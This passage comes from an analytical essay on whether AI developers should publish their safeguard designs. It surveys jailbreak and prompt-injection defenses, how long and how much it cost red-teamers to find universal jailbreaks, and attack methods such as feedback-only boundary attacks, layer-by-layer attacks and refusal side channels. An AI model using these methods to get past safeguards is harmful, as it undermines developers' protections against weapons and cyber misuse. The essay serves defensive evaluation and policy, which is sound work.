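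CaMeL is the exception in the table. It has one model plan the agent's actions without seeing untrusted data, and ordinary software then tracks where each piece of data may go, instead of teaching a model to recognize malicious text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it with a new kind of attack that plants false data instead of instructions. Only CaMeL's strictest setting stopped every attempt. Its looser settings and all the other defenses let through between 22% and 50% of attempts. This design suits tasks where the agent can plan its steps in advance, but it can't judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon. CaMeL's record is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak defense could last as long.

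### Why the defenses passed their developers' tests

Most developers tested their defenses on a fixed set of attacks that other people had designed for other targets. Developers often also train a defense on examples of the same attacks, so a good score may show only that the defense has learned to recognize them. In the data injection study, testing against older injection attacks couldn't show whether a defense worked. Every defense tested let through less than 1% of these attacks, but so did the agent with no added defense, because its underlying model had already learned to ignore them.

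Researchers still test defenses against known jailbreaks, despite criticism of the practice. *SoK* (2026), a review published in September, did this for a set of defenses and measured average attack success rates of 0% against Prompt Guard and 3.56% against JBShield, which checks a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak. Four months earlier, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) had already broken JBShield with an attack designed to suppress one of the two signals it uses. *SoK* warns against relying on any single attack. One defense it tested stopped three attacks completely but let a fourth through 66% of the time.

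Cost is another reason. Li and colleagues say human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and a university group with a deadline may not be able to pay for it. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because if they break their own defense they may have nothing left to publish.

Some developers now attack their own defenses. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a defense that detects hijacked agents by planting fake tools as traps. Its developers wrote 48 attacks that assume three levels of knowledge about the defense, up to complete knowledge, and ran them 1,728 times in total across four models. No attack escaped detection on the two commercial models. But one of them refused every attack, and 43 attacks succeeded against the other, so the traps were tested only 43 times on these models. By the rule of three, the true escape rate could still be about 7%. On the two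 open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. The developers also wrote the attacks in advance, while a determined attacker would revise each one after seeing it fail.

*Revisiting JBShield* tested its proposed replacement against an attacker who knew the whole defense, including its alarm threshold. This attacker, the strongest in the paper, succeeded 7% of the time using 13 times as much computation. This is a much better test than most of these defenses got, but the same people built both the defense and the attack, so the 7% still needs checking by outside researchers who are trying to break the defense.

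In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* found that testing of defenses for web-browsing agents was still patchy. The developers of one recent defense had tried a single fixed instruction aimed at their filter, and the developers of another had not considered attacks tailored to it.

### Does the record contain only the weak defenses?

A list of broken defenses can't show what share of all defenses would break. Carlini and colleagues searched for image defenses and found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose one. Some were false matches, but the team confirmed 211 distinct defenses with public code. The thirty or so known to have failed are a small part of either number. Researchers have never seriously attacked most of the rest. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is partly because the field doesn't usually treat breaking one defense as a research contribution. Researchers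 save their breaks for papers that cover eight or thirteen defenses at once, or never write them up.

Attackers also choose what to attack. A defense is easier to attack if its code is public and its model is small, and more worth attacking if its claims are famous. The 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* were not a random sample. If they had been, breaking all 12 would show with 95% confidence that at least 78% of defenses like them can be broken, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05. But Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They name three such designs, and counting those as unbroken gives 12 breaks out of 15 and lowers the bound to 56%.

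Published reports of failed attacks are harder to find. The 2% result against circuit breakers appeared only in a paper about an attack that worked well on other targets.

Still, selection can't easily explain everything. Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defenses against prompt injection in 2025 and, according to the web agent paper, broke all of them. Li and colleagues attacked some of the strongest defenses of their time, and their attacks succeeded on more than half the requests against each. If attackers were mostly choosing weak defenses, studies that tested several well-regarded ones should have found more that held.

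Published results support the claim that a capable attacker who tries can break most published defenses that rely on retraining the model or adding a filter. They don't show how long this typically takes, because a break within three hours gets more attention, and more mentions in the introductions of later papers, than a break after two years.

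## How fast safeguards on released models were broken

A company that sells access to a model can put several safeguards around it, watch how people attack them, and repair any that are broken. Few of the defenses in research papers had those advantages. Skilled attackers keep breaking the commercial safeguards too, but the best ones now take hours to break instead of minutes.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

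The main public data on how long it takes to break released models' safeguards comes from UK AISI. The series begins with figures Davies gave in a talk published in December 2025, including 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. By the time of the talk, the team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

Seven hours is roughly forty times as long as 10 minutes, but Davies compares only two models, without naming them, and the two times cover different kinds of work. The 10 minutes went into applying a known attack, while the seven hours presumably went into finding a new one. Blocking known attacks is useful because it stops everyone who can only copy them, but it alone may account for much of the increase.

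Davies's other comparisons show that protection was uneven. On a single model, the team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Open-weight models had improved much less, because attackers can change the weights to remove the guardrails.

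Davies attributes the gains to investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, people attacked many models, whose scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted. A developer that wants a robust model therefore has to invest in robustness separately, through classifiers or targeted training. The gap between five hours and 10 minutes suggests that developers had put most of that investment into biology.

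### Cyber jailbreaks in every round

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

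OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private testing organizations began attacking the system on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before the launch on July 9.

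That computing time had closed off the attacks it found, but UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, apparently without weakening its abilities. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

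These testers had grey-box access, which gave them help an ordinary attacker wouldn't get, including a view of the safety monitor's reasoning. Outsiders would probably need longer, and they would risk losing their accounts.

| Model | Harm | Time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Not stated | About 10 minutes, with a known attack | Davies |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Not stated | Over 7 hours | Davies |
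| Unnamed | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| Same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI |

Comparable times are hard to find for the models released since then, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Other evidence on newer models

Most of what developers and testers have published about newer models doesn't measure how long safeguards took to break. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer conversations, but doesn't report how many hours it took to jailbreak either model. Refusals on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% to 91.5%. This large increase can't be converted into hours, because an attacker needs only one working jailbreak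 and can keep looking for it among the 8.5% of requests that the model didn't refuse.

Improvement has also differed by subject. In OpenAI's tests without the added safeguards, GPT-6 Sol responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On cybersecurity requests based on real chats, it scored 95.7%, down from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI said it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version with its classifiers switched off that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. After the report,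 OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

Every version with the full production safeguards refused these requests throughout, so the classifiers made up for the weakness in the model's training. But SecureBio measured refusals of harmful requests, not how long a determined attacker would need to get around those refusals.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.1, but this does not rule out less severe ones. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless work. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, measured the models' hacking ability with the cyber safeguards disabled, so it did not test those safeguards.

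### Anthropic's second-generation classifiers

Anthropic announced a second generation of Constitutional Classifiers in January 2026, after finding that the first was vulnerable to attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and attacks that got the model to disguise its answer. The original system checked inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmful only when read with the question. Anthropic replaced the two filters with a single classifier that checks the question and answer together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but took 50% more computation.

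To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic added a first check that screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The model already produces those activations, so running the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe flags an exchange, a stronger stage that combines a probe with the exchange classifier makes the final decision. A false alarm from the first check therefore uses a little extra computation but doesn't by itself block the user.

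The complete system increases computation by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original. These reductions also matter for security, because a developer is more likely to leave a safeguard on for everyone if it uses little computation and rarely annoys customers.

Testers attacked the new system for over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that the probes should be hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal state. But other attackers may have better tools than these testers, such as the automated attack that UK AISI announced in February 2026.

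### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI has tested how well safeguards withstand an attacker who has little money and relies mostly on public techniques. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play and encoded text, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in over 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker chose another 500 by hand, favouring building blocks that usually work.

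They tried these 1,500 jailbreaks on each model with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tested every jailbreak on a few requests, then ran all 360 requests only with the jailbreaks that did well. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
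|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone at $24. Having an expert choose the jailbreaks made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-picked jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The hand-picked jailbreaks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

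The $14,000 figure is only a lower bound on the price. None of 1,000 random attempts produced a universal jailbreak, which suggests, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of these combinations are universal. An attacker choosing at random should therefore expect to need at least 333 attempts, compared with about 16 for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true number could be 400 or 400,000, or the collection might contain no universal jailbreak for these models.

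The gap is also wider in dollars than in attempts. The floor for the two strongest models is about 240 times Grok's cost but only about 21 times its number of attempts, so by this rough count each attempt on them cost over ten times as much. Some of that difference probably comes from what the developers charge per query, so a developer could raise its model's "cost to jailbreak" by raising its prices. However, all 1,500 jailbreaks failed against each of the two strongest models, and that result doesn't depend on prices.

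The strict grading may have hidden some jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 answers labelled by people, the graders counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and even where the count is zero, some jailbreaks may work on most requests.

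### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI did not test attacks that adjust to a target's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, although Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The omission matters little for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fixed attacks had already broken, but a great deal for the models that scored zero, because adaptive attacks might still break them.

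Even when FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreaks for a model, experts may be able to develop one quickly. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.5 in 1,500 attempts, but UK AISI's experts had developed one in six hours. FAR.AI also found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, days after OpenAI had reported that UK AISI found them in every round of testing before launch. However, UK AISI's testers had inside information and may have faced earlier versions of the safeguards.

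*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker was an uncensored open-weight model, with no human expert involved. Against Fable 5, fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play succeeded 17 times in almost 47,000 attempts. A search that rewrote prompts based on the model's responses succeeded on 393 requests, or 5%, usually within one or two rewrites.

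These are single harmful answers, not universal jailbreaks, and the requests range from misinformation to copyright. The same search succeeded less often on Fable 5 than on the older Opus 4.8, where it succeeded on 8.5% of requests, largely because Fable 5 more often gave no answer. Fable 5 answered 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. That fits Davies's view that gains come from targeted safeguards, although Franco doesn't establish which safeguard stopped the answers.

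On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, attackers succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

### Same-day jailbreak claims

People often announce on social media that they have jailbroken a new model on the day it comes out. Such a claim is consistent with an expert test that took seven hours, since seven hours is less than a day. Thousands of people may also be trying at once. If a safeguard takes an average of 1,000 hours of attack to break, and 1,000 people each spend an hour on it on launch day, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

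Many of these claims also concern harms that the developer has defended against less heavily. Davies says this is one reason outsiders find the evidence confusing when a system card makes a model look robust but people on Twitter quickly post toxic output from it. Both can be accurate if the system card is about biological weapons and the posts are about insults. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 46% of requests about psychological manipulation under one kind of attack, while both Fable models' rates were close to zero for requests about developing exploits.

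The person making the claim may also use a lower threshold. Someone can post a screenshot of a single forbidden answer, but FAR.AI's threshold requires success on more than three quarters of a domain. Where a developer blocks harmless requests as a safety margin, a real bypass may yield nothing dangerous. Anthropic set Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, because a model can't easily tell who has permission. Someone who gets help with an authorized test has bypassed the safeguard, but may have received only what many security professionals use every day.

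Sometimes an answer counted as a successful attack isn't harmful. Franco's attack software scored answers as it ran, and a panel of five other models then checked the apparent successes. At least four of the five judges confirmed only 15.5% of them for one attack on Opus 4.8, but 93.8% for another attack on Fable 5.1. A reader who sees only the attacker's own score can't tell how many of the successes a panel would confirm.

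Even an answer that looks dangerous may be wrong. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks against its first classifiers cut the model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as little as 32%. Few people who post a supposed weapon recipe will have tested it, and testing it would be dangerous. FAR.AI's human labellers, who weren't weapons experts, checked whether answers were specific and consistent, not whether they would work. Cyber claims are easier to check because testers can run the code in a closed environment. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 left the model's scores on hacking benchmarks roughly unchanged.

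Judging a jailbreak also requires knowing which model produced the answer. Anthropic says that when Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber use, the system falls back to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a user can get a helpful answer in a Fable 5 conversation without having reached Fable 5's own hacking abilities. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected the claim, but a developer has an interest in the verdict too. To settle such a dispute, an outside tester would need the full set of prompts and answers, which a screenshot seldom provides.

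### Which attacks have slowed

Safeguards have slowed people who copy public jailbreaks more than other attackers. Fixed combinations of known techniques now rarely produce reliable help with weapons or cyberattacks from the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models, so someone without the skill or software to adapt an attack may fail. In July 2026, the same person could still break the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300.

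Experts also take longer to break safeguards than they used to, most clearly in biology, where UK AISI needed hours to break a model whose safeguards against other harms failed in minutes. Breaking cybersecurity safeguards also appears to take hours, but the time has not risen steadily. The institute took six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's much larger effort. Safeguards could be improving even if these times stay level, because attackers improve as well. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the institute's team develops more sophisticated attacks. Separating the two effects would require testing this year's safeguards against last year's attacks, using only last year's knowledge.

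How much this delays a real attacker depends on which models can do what the attacker needs. If several can, the attacker can use the one with the weakest safeguards, and the hours experts spend attacking Fable 5 are irrelevant. Strong safeguards delay the attacker longer when only the best-defended models are capable enough.

A newer version isn't always harder to break. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Together with the setbacks in Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, this means that the time it took to break one version can't be assumed to hold for the next without retesting.

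## Whether publication caused the speed

Step 2 of the argument for secrecy is that publication makes defenses fall sooner. A short gap between a paper and a break can't establish this, because publishing a defense does more than reveal its design. It also alerts people to a target, gives them a claim to disprove, and often provides code or a live system to attack. Any of these could cause a quick break.

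Cygnet was reportedly broken within three hours of people gaining chat access, though its paper had been out for weeks. If that account is right, the speed depended more on access to the model than on the paper. The effect of disclosure is also hard to isolate in software security. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI systems on both disclosed and nonpublic software flaws, and warns that comparing the two can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of task difficulty, choice of system and scoring.

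### Sorting the known cases

Most attacks on research defenses used the published details. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues designed an attack for each of eight defenses. *Revisiting JBShield* gave its attacker the defense's calibration data and detection thresholds. These researchers started with full knowledge because they wanted to test the worst case, so their use of the details doesn't show that the attacks needed them. The automated attack on MELON, for example, already succeeded 76% of the time without the paper and code.

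**Some attacks did not need the published details of the defense.** According to Anthropic, the people who beat its public demo mainly used ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and prompt injection. All of these are general techniques. The ciphers targeted the classifier that screens answers, so knowing it existed helped, but users could guess that from seeing an answer stop partway through. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without taking account of how either model's safeguards worked.

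Some breaks can't be attributed to publication. One apparent break of Anthropic's prototype resulted from a programming error that Anthropic hadn't known about, so no document could have revealed it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes breaks of classifiers that the public had not yet seen. One universal jailbreak found by testers from UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, led Anthropic to restructure the whole system. But Anthropic had given these testers the architecture and a list of known weaknesses, so they knew the design even though the public did not.

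**Unpublished and apparently unbroken.** If secrecy works, its successes would fall in this category, but outsiders can't count them. The fixes that Anthropic and OpenAI made after the British institute's attack in February 2026 may belong here. An unbroken record is also weaker evidence of security when the design is secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access.

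Some cases fit more than one group. Anthropic published the architecture of Constitutional Classifiers (level 3) but not the weights or thresholds (level 4), so the same break can count as "published" at level 3 and "unpublished" at level 4. The strict version of CaMeL fits none of the groups. Its design was public and it had no known break by July 2026, so publication alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a defense will be broken.

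### The prototype and the demo

Anthropic's two tests of Constitutional Classifiers don't isolate the effect of publication, because other conditions also changed between them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the prototype, which Anthropic tested before publishing the method. Somebody found one in the demo within a week of publication, but the demo used a later, less strict version of the system and was open to anyone, not just selected applicants. Its grader also gave instant feedback, Anthropic added prizes partway through, and there were fewer questions, all about chemical weapons.

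Attackers' knowledge of the design may have changed less than any of these. Anthropic had described the architecture to the prototype's participants, so both groups had at least an outline of the system. Even if everything else had been equal, the comparison would have tested only the effect of publishing the rest of the paper.

### An attack that saw only "blocked" or "not blocked"

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* showed that an attack can succeed without details of a defense's design. The institute built a fully automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each attempt. It produced universal jailbreaks for two deployed safeguards, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI then tested the jailbreaks on difficult questions about biological misuse that it hadn't used to develop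 them, and scored each answer by whether it contained specific technical details.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $330 | About $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score | 25.5%, or 68% with basic prompting strategies | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with basic prompting strategies | 94.3% |

The cost works out at a twentieth of a cent per query or less, excluding labour. The attack took months of research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The low price therefore applies to someone who already has a working version, and the institute withheld its code and some of the details.

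UK AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the developer banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. This makes account monitoring a more serious obstacle to the attack than secrecy about the classifier's design. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because better classifiers alone may not stop the attack.

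UK AISI already knew a lot about both systems, which weakens the result as evidence about secrecy. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the institute unreleased safeguard prototypes, internal policy guidance and access to the safety monitors' reasoning. Anthropic had shared its architecture and live classifier scores. The attack can run without any of this, but a team that had never seen inside such systems might have taken longer to invent it.

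Withholding some information had also worked for a while, because most earlier automated attacks needed feedback such as the classifier's confidence scores and failed against a system that revealed only its decision.

### What a product leaks without publishing anything

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two ways. In machine learning, it usually means that the attacker knows the defense, while in security it means that the attacker refines the attack by interacting with the target repeatedly. A developer that withholds its papers hinders only the first kind of attacker, because the second learns from the product.

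McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested an attack of the second kind on a layered defense they had built from an open-weight model, a classifier that screened requests and another that screened answers. The strongest ready-made attack they tried failed on every request in a set of clearly harmful ones. They then attacked the layers one at a time. This succeeded on 71% of the requests when they could see which layer had stopped each attempt, and on 33% when they developed the attack on a substitute system and transferred it to the target.

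McKenzie and colleagues treat the signal of which layer is blocking as critical, and write that a developer can prevent the stronger attack by hiding that signal. But the two figures don't measure the value of the signal alone. The attack that used it took 507 GPU-hours to develop, compared with 15 for the transferred one. The substitute system also used simpler instructions than the target, which probably made transfer harder. Both differences probably widen the gap between the figures. The transferred attack did have some access to the target, because the researchers saved time by checking candidates against the target's individual layers, and this probably narrows the gap.

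The 33% is also worrying because that attack sent the target only 40 queries per request, which would give monitors much less to notice than UK AISI's hundreds of thousands.

Commercial products leaked the same signal. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's responses to software developers showed which component had blocked a query. GPT-5's responses didn't show this directly, but an attacker could infer it from side channels (indirect clues such as response times). The researchers found vulnerabilities in both by attacking their components separately. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every query through every layer, even after one has flagged it, so that response times don't reveal which layer did.

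These measures have drawbacks. Running every layer takes more computation, and an honest user who gets a uniform refusal can't tell what to change. The problem is worse for AI agents. *FORK* (2026) studies a setting where the agent receives an explanation when a guardrail rejects an action, and the attacker can read it too.

Even a silent guardrail reveals its decision, because the attacker can see whether the action took effect. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, so UK AISI's 660,000 queries yielded at most 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes. If a product also reveals which of three layers stopped a request, each query has four possible outcomes and yields at most two bits. The extra bit may help the attacker more than its size suggests, because the attacker learns which part of the attack to work on. If a developer keeps its paper private but labels its refusals,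 the labels may help attackers more than the paper would have.

### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could isolate the effect of publication by recruiting teams of attackers and randomly choosing which ones receive the safeguard's design document. All the teams would attack the same safeguard, with the same questions, access, grader and prizes. The design would have to be unpublished, or the other teams could look it up. The developer would measure how many hours each team works before its first universal jailbreak, treating teams that never succeed as censored cases.

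What such an experiment can detect depends mainly on how many breaks it produces. If the document makes teams r times faster, a standard approximation for trials of this kind gives

breaks needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a doubling of speed takes about 65 breaks, and detecting a fivefold increase takes about 12. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 65 breaks would take around 240,000 hours of attack. Sixty-five teams that needed six hours each, as UK AISI did for GPT-5.5, would take about 400 hours in total, but there probably aren't that many such teams. Each team could instead attack several safeguards, with the document for some and without it for others.

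Developers could test on a small scale, with little extra effort, whether publishing a description of their safeguards helps attackers break them faster. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recommends that testers know at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers will, including any description the developer plans to publish. A developer that follows this advice could give the description to half its testers at the start and to the rest later.

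### The closest existing experiments

The closest thing to this experiment on a language model safeguard comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that uses lists of allowed and blocked kinds of request to keep customer-facing agents to their intended tasks. They had six AI models attack the filter with three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, and the exact wording of the list of allowed requests.

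The list helped attackers most. Knowing the exact model gave them no further advantage once they knew the guardrail existed. Even when the most capable attacker had the full list, the guardrail blocked over 85% of its attacks, and detected at least 90% in all other scenarios. The attackers refused to make between 17% and 71% of first-turn attacks, which makes the comparison less reliable. There was also no group without any knowledge of the design, and staying on topic is a different task from withholding weapons information. Uber published the lists for its four test agents but withheld the exact prompt it uses in production, citing security risks and proprietary details.

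Other tests could support a similar comparison. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tests attacks that use knowledge of the defenses separately from attacks that learn from up to five attempts. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates AI operators in a control room and can either limit the attacker to redacted summaries or reveal the guardrails' reasoning. Neither test gives a design document to randomly chosen human teams.

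Network security does have a randomized experiment with professionals. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses a day-long exercise in which 123 professional testers attacked copies of a simulated network. Some copies contained 50 decoy machines alongside the 50 real ones. Some testers were told that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

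The participants who faced decoys and had the warning made the least progress. They set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who faced decoys without a warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception, and one participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned participants. The researchers reject the explanation that the warning helped them avoid traps, because the warned group kept setting off decoy alarms throughout the day.

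The warning was a single vague sentence, so the result is evidence only about disclosing that a defense exists. Also, decoys work by confusing people, while a classifier can block a request whether or not the attacker is confused. Still, the result is a reason to give some teams in the proposed experiment a document with no useful content, to separate the effect of the details from that of being told something.

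Experiments on software suggest that hiding a design can slow attackers considerably. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016) had students attack two programs, each in its original form and in a version that disguised how it stored data. The disguise reduced the rate of successful attacks sixfold. In *A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues found that renaming the parts of a program hindered student attackers more than a more complex technique did. But those students had to understand a program to tamper with it, whereas someone attacking a chatbot only has to find a prompt that works.

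### Which details help attackers most

Developers' experience with government testers suggests that inside information helps. OpenAI says this information made UK AISI's testing more efficient and exposed failures that outsiders would have found much harder to reach. Anthropic says its documentation let testers target promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". But both companies gave testers many kinds of help at once, so these accounts can't show which details mattered most. The ranking below, which starts with the details most useful to an attacker, is therefore a judgment based on the evidence so far.

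| Rank | What the developer discloses | Likely help | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known breaks (level 5) | Very large until repaired | Attackers can copy a working method |
| 2 | Weights, thresholds and training data (level 4) | Large | Attackers can practise on a private copy |
| 3 | Architecture and training method (level 3) | Small to moderate | Attackers learn which layers exist and can build a better substitute |
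| 4 | What the safeguard should block (level 2) | Usually small | Attackers can learn much of this by asking |
| 5 | That a safeguard exists (level 1) | Little or none | The first refusal reveals it |

Known breaks come first because they can remove the need for research, as in the British testers' ten-minute break. A general description of a break helps much less than a working prompt, and even the prompt may be of little use once the defense is repaired.

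The order of ranks 3 and 4 is the least certain. A broad list of forbidden subjects probably helps attackers little, but in Uber's test the exact wording of the rules helped them more than the model and prompt structure did. If a filter works directly from written rules, publishing those rules is nearly the same as publishing the filter.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes a format for documenting AI systems, would have developers publish the design, evaluation methods and broad hazards, but restrict filter thresholds, testers' prompts and instructions for bypassing safeguards. It bases this on the history of open-source software rather than on a test with AI attackers, but there is a practical reason to draw the line between levels 3 and 4. An attacker with a classifier's weights can send 660,000 queries to a private copy, where the developer can't see them or ban anyone. Even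 if the classifier stays private, attackers can practise on similar models, so McKenzie and colleagues warn against releasing close relatives of a safeguard model, either as open-weight models or through a public moderation service.

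## Open designs and secret keys in cryptography

A developer that publishes its method but keeps its classifier's weights private seems to be following standard practice in cryptography. Cryptographers assume that attackers will learn a cipher's design, so they make its security depend only on keeping a key secret. The key is a short value that users can change without altering the design. Cryptographers have over a century of experience with open and secret designs, but whether that experience applies to AI depends partly on whether a safeguard can have a key.

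### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon claimed

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation that accompanies Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon restated the idea as an assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used", including how likely the user is to choose each key, but not which key the user chose.

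Neither statement requires anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas, a security researcher who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that designers only have to treat the method as public while they create it, and can then keep it secret.

Kerckhoffs also argued separately for openness. He urged the French army to give up secret methods and adopt a system that its military schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy. He reasoned that when many people hold a secret, any battle can expose it. This argument is weaker for a classifier that runs only on its developer's servers, although staff and outside testers may still know how it works.

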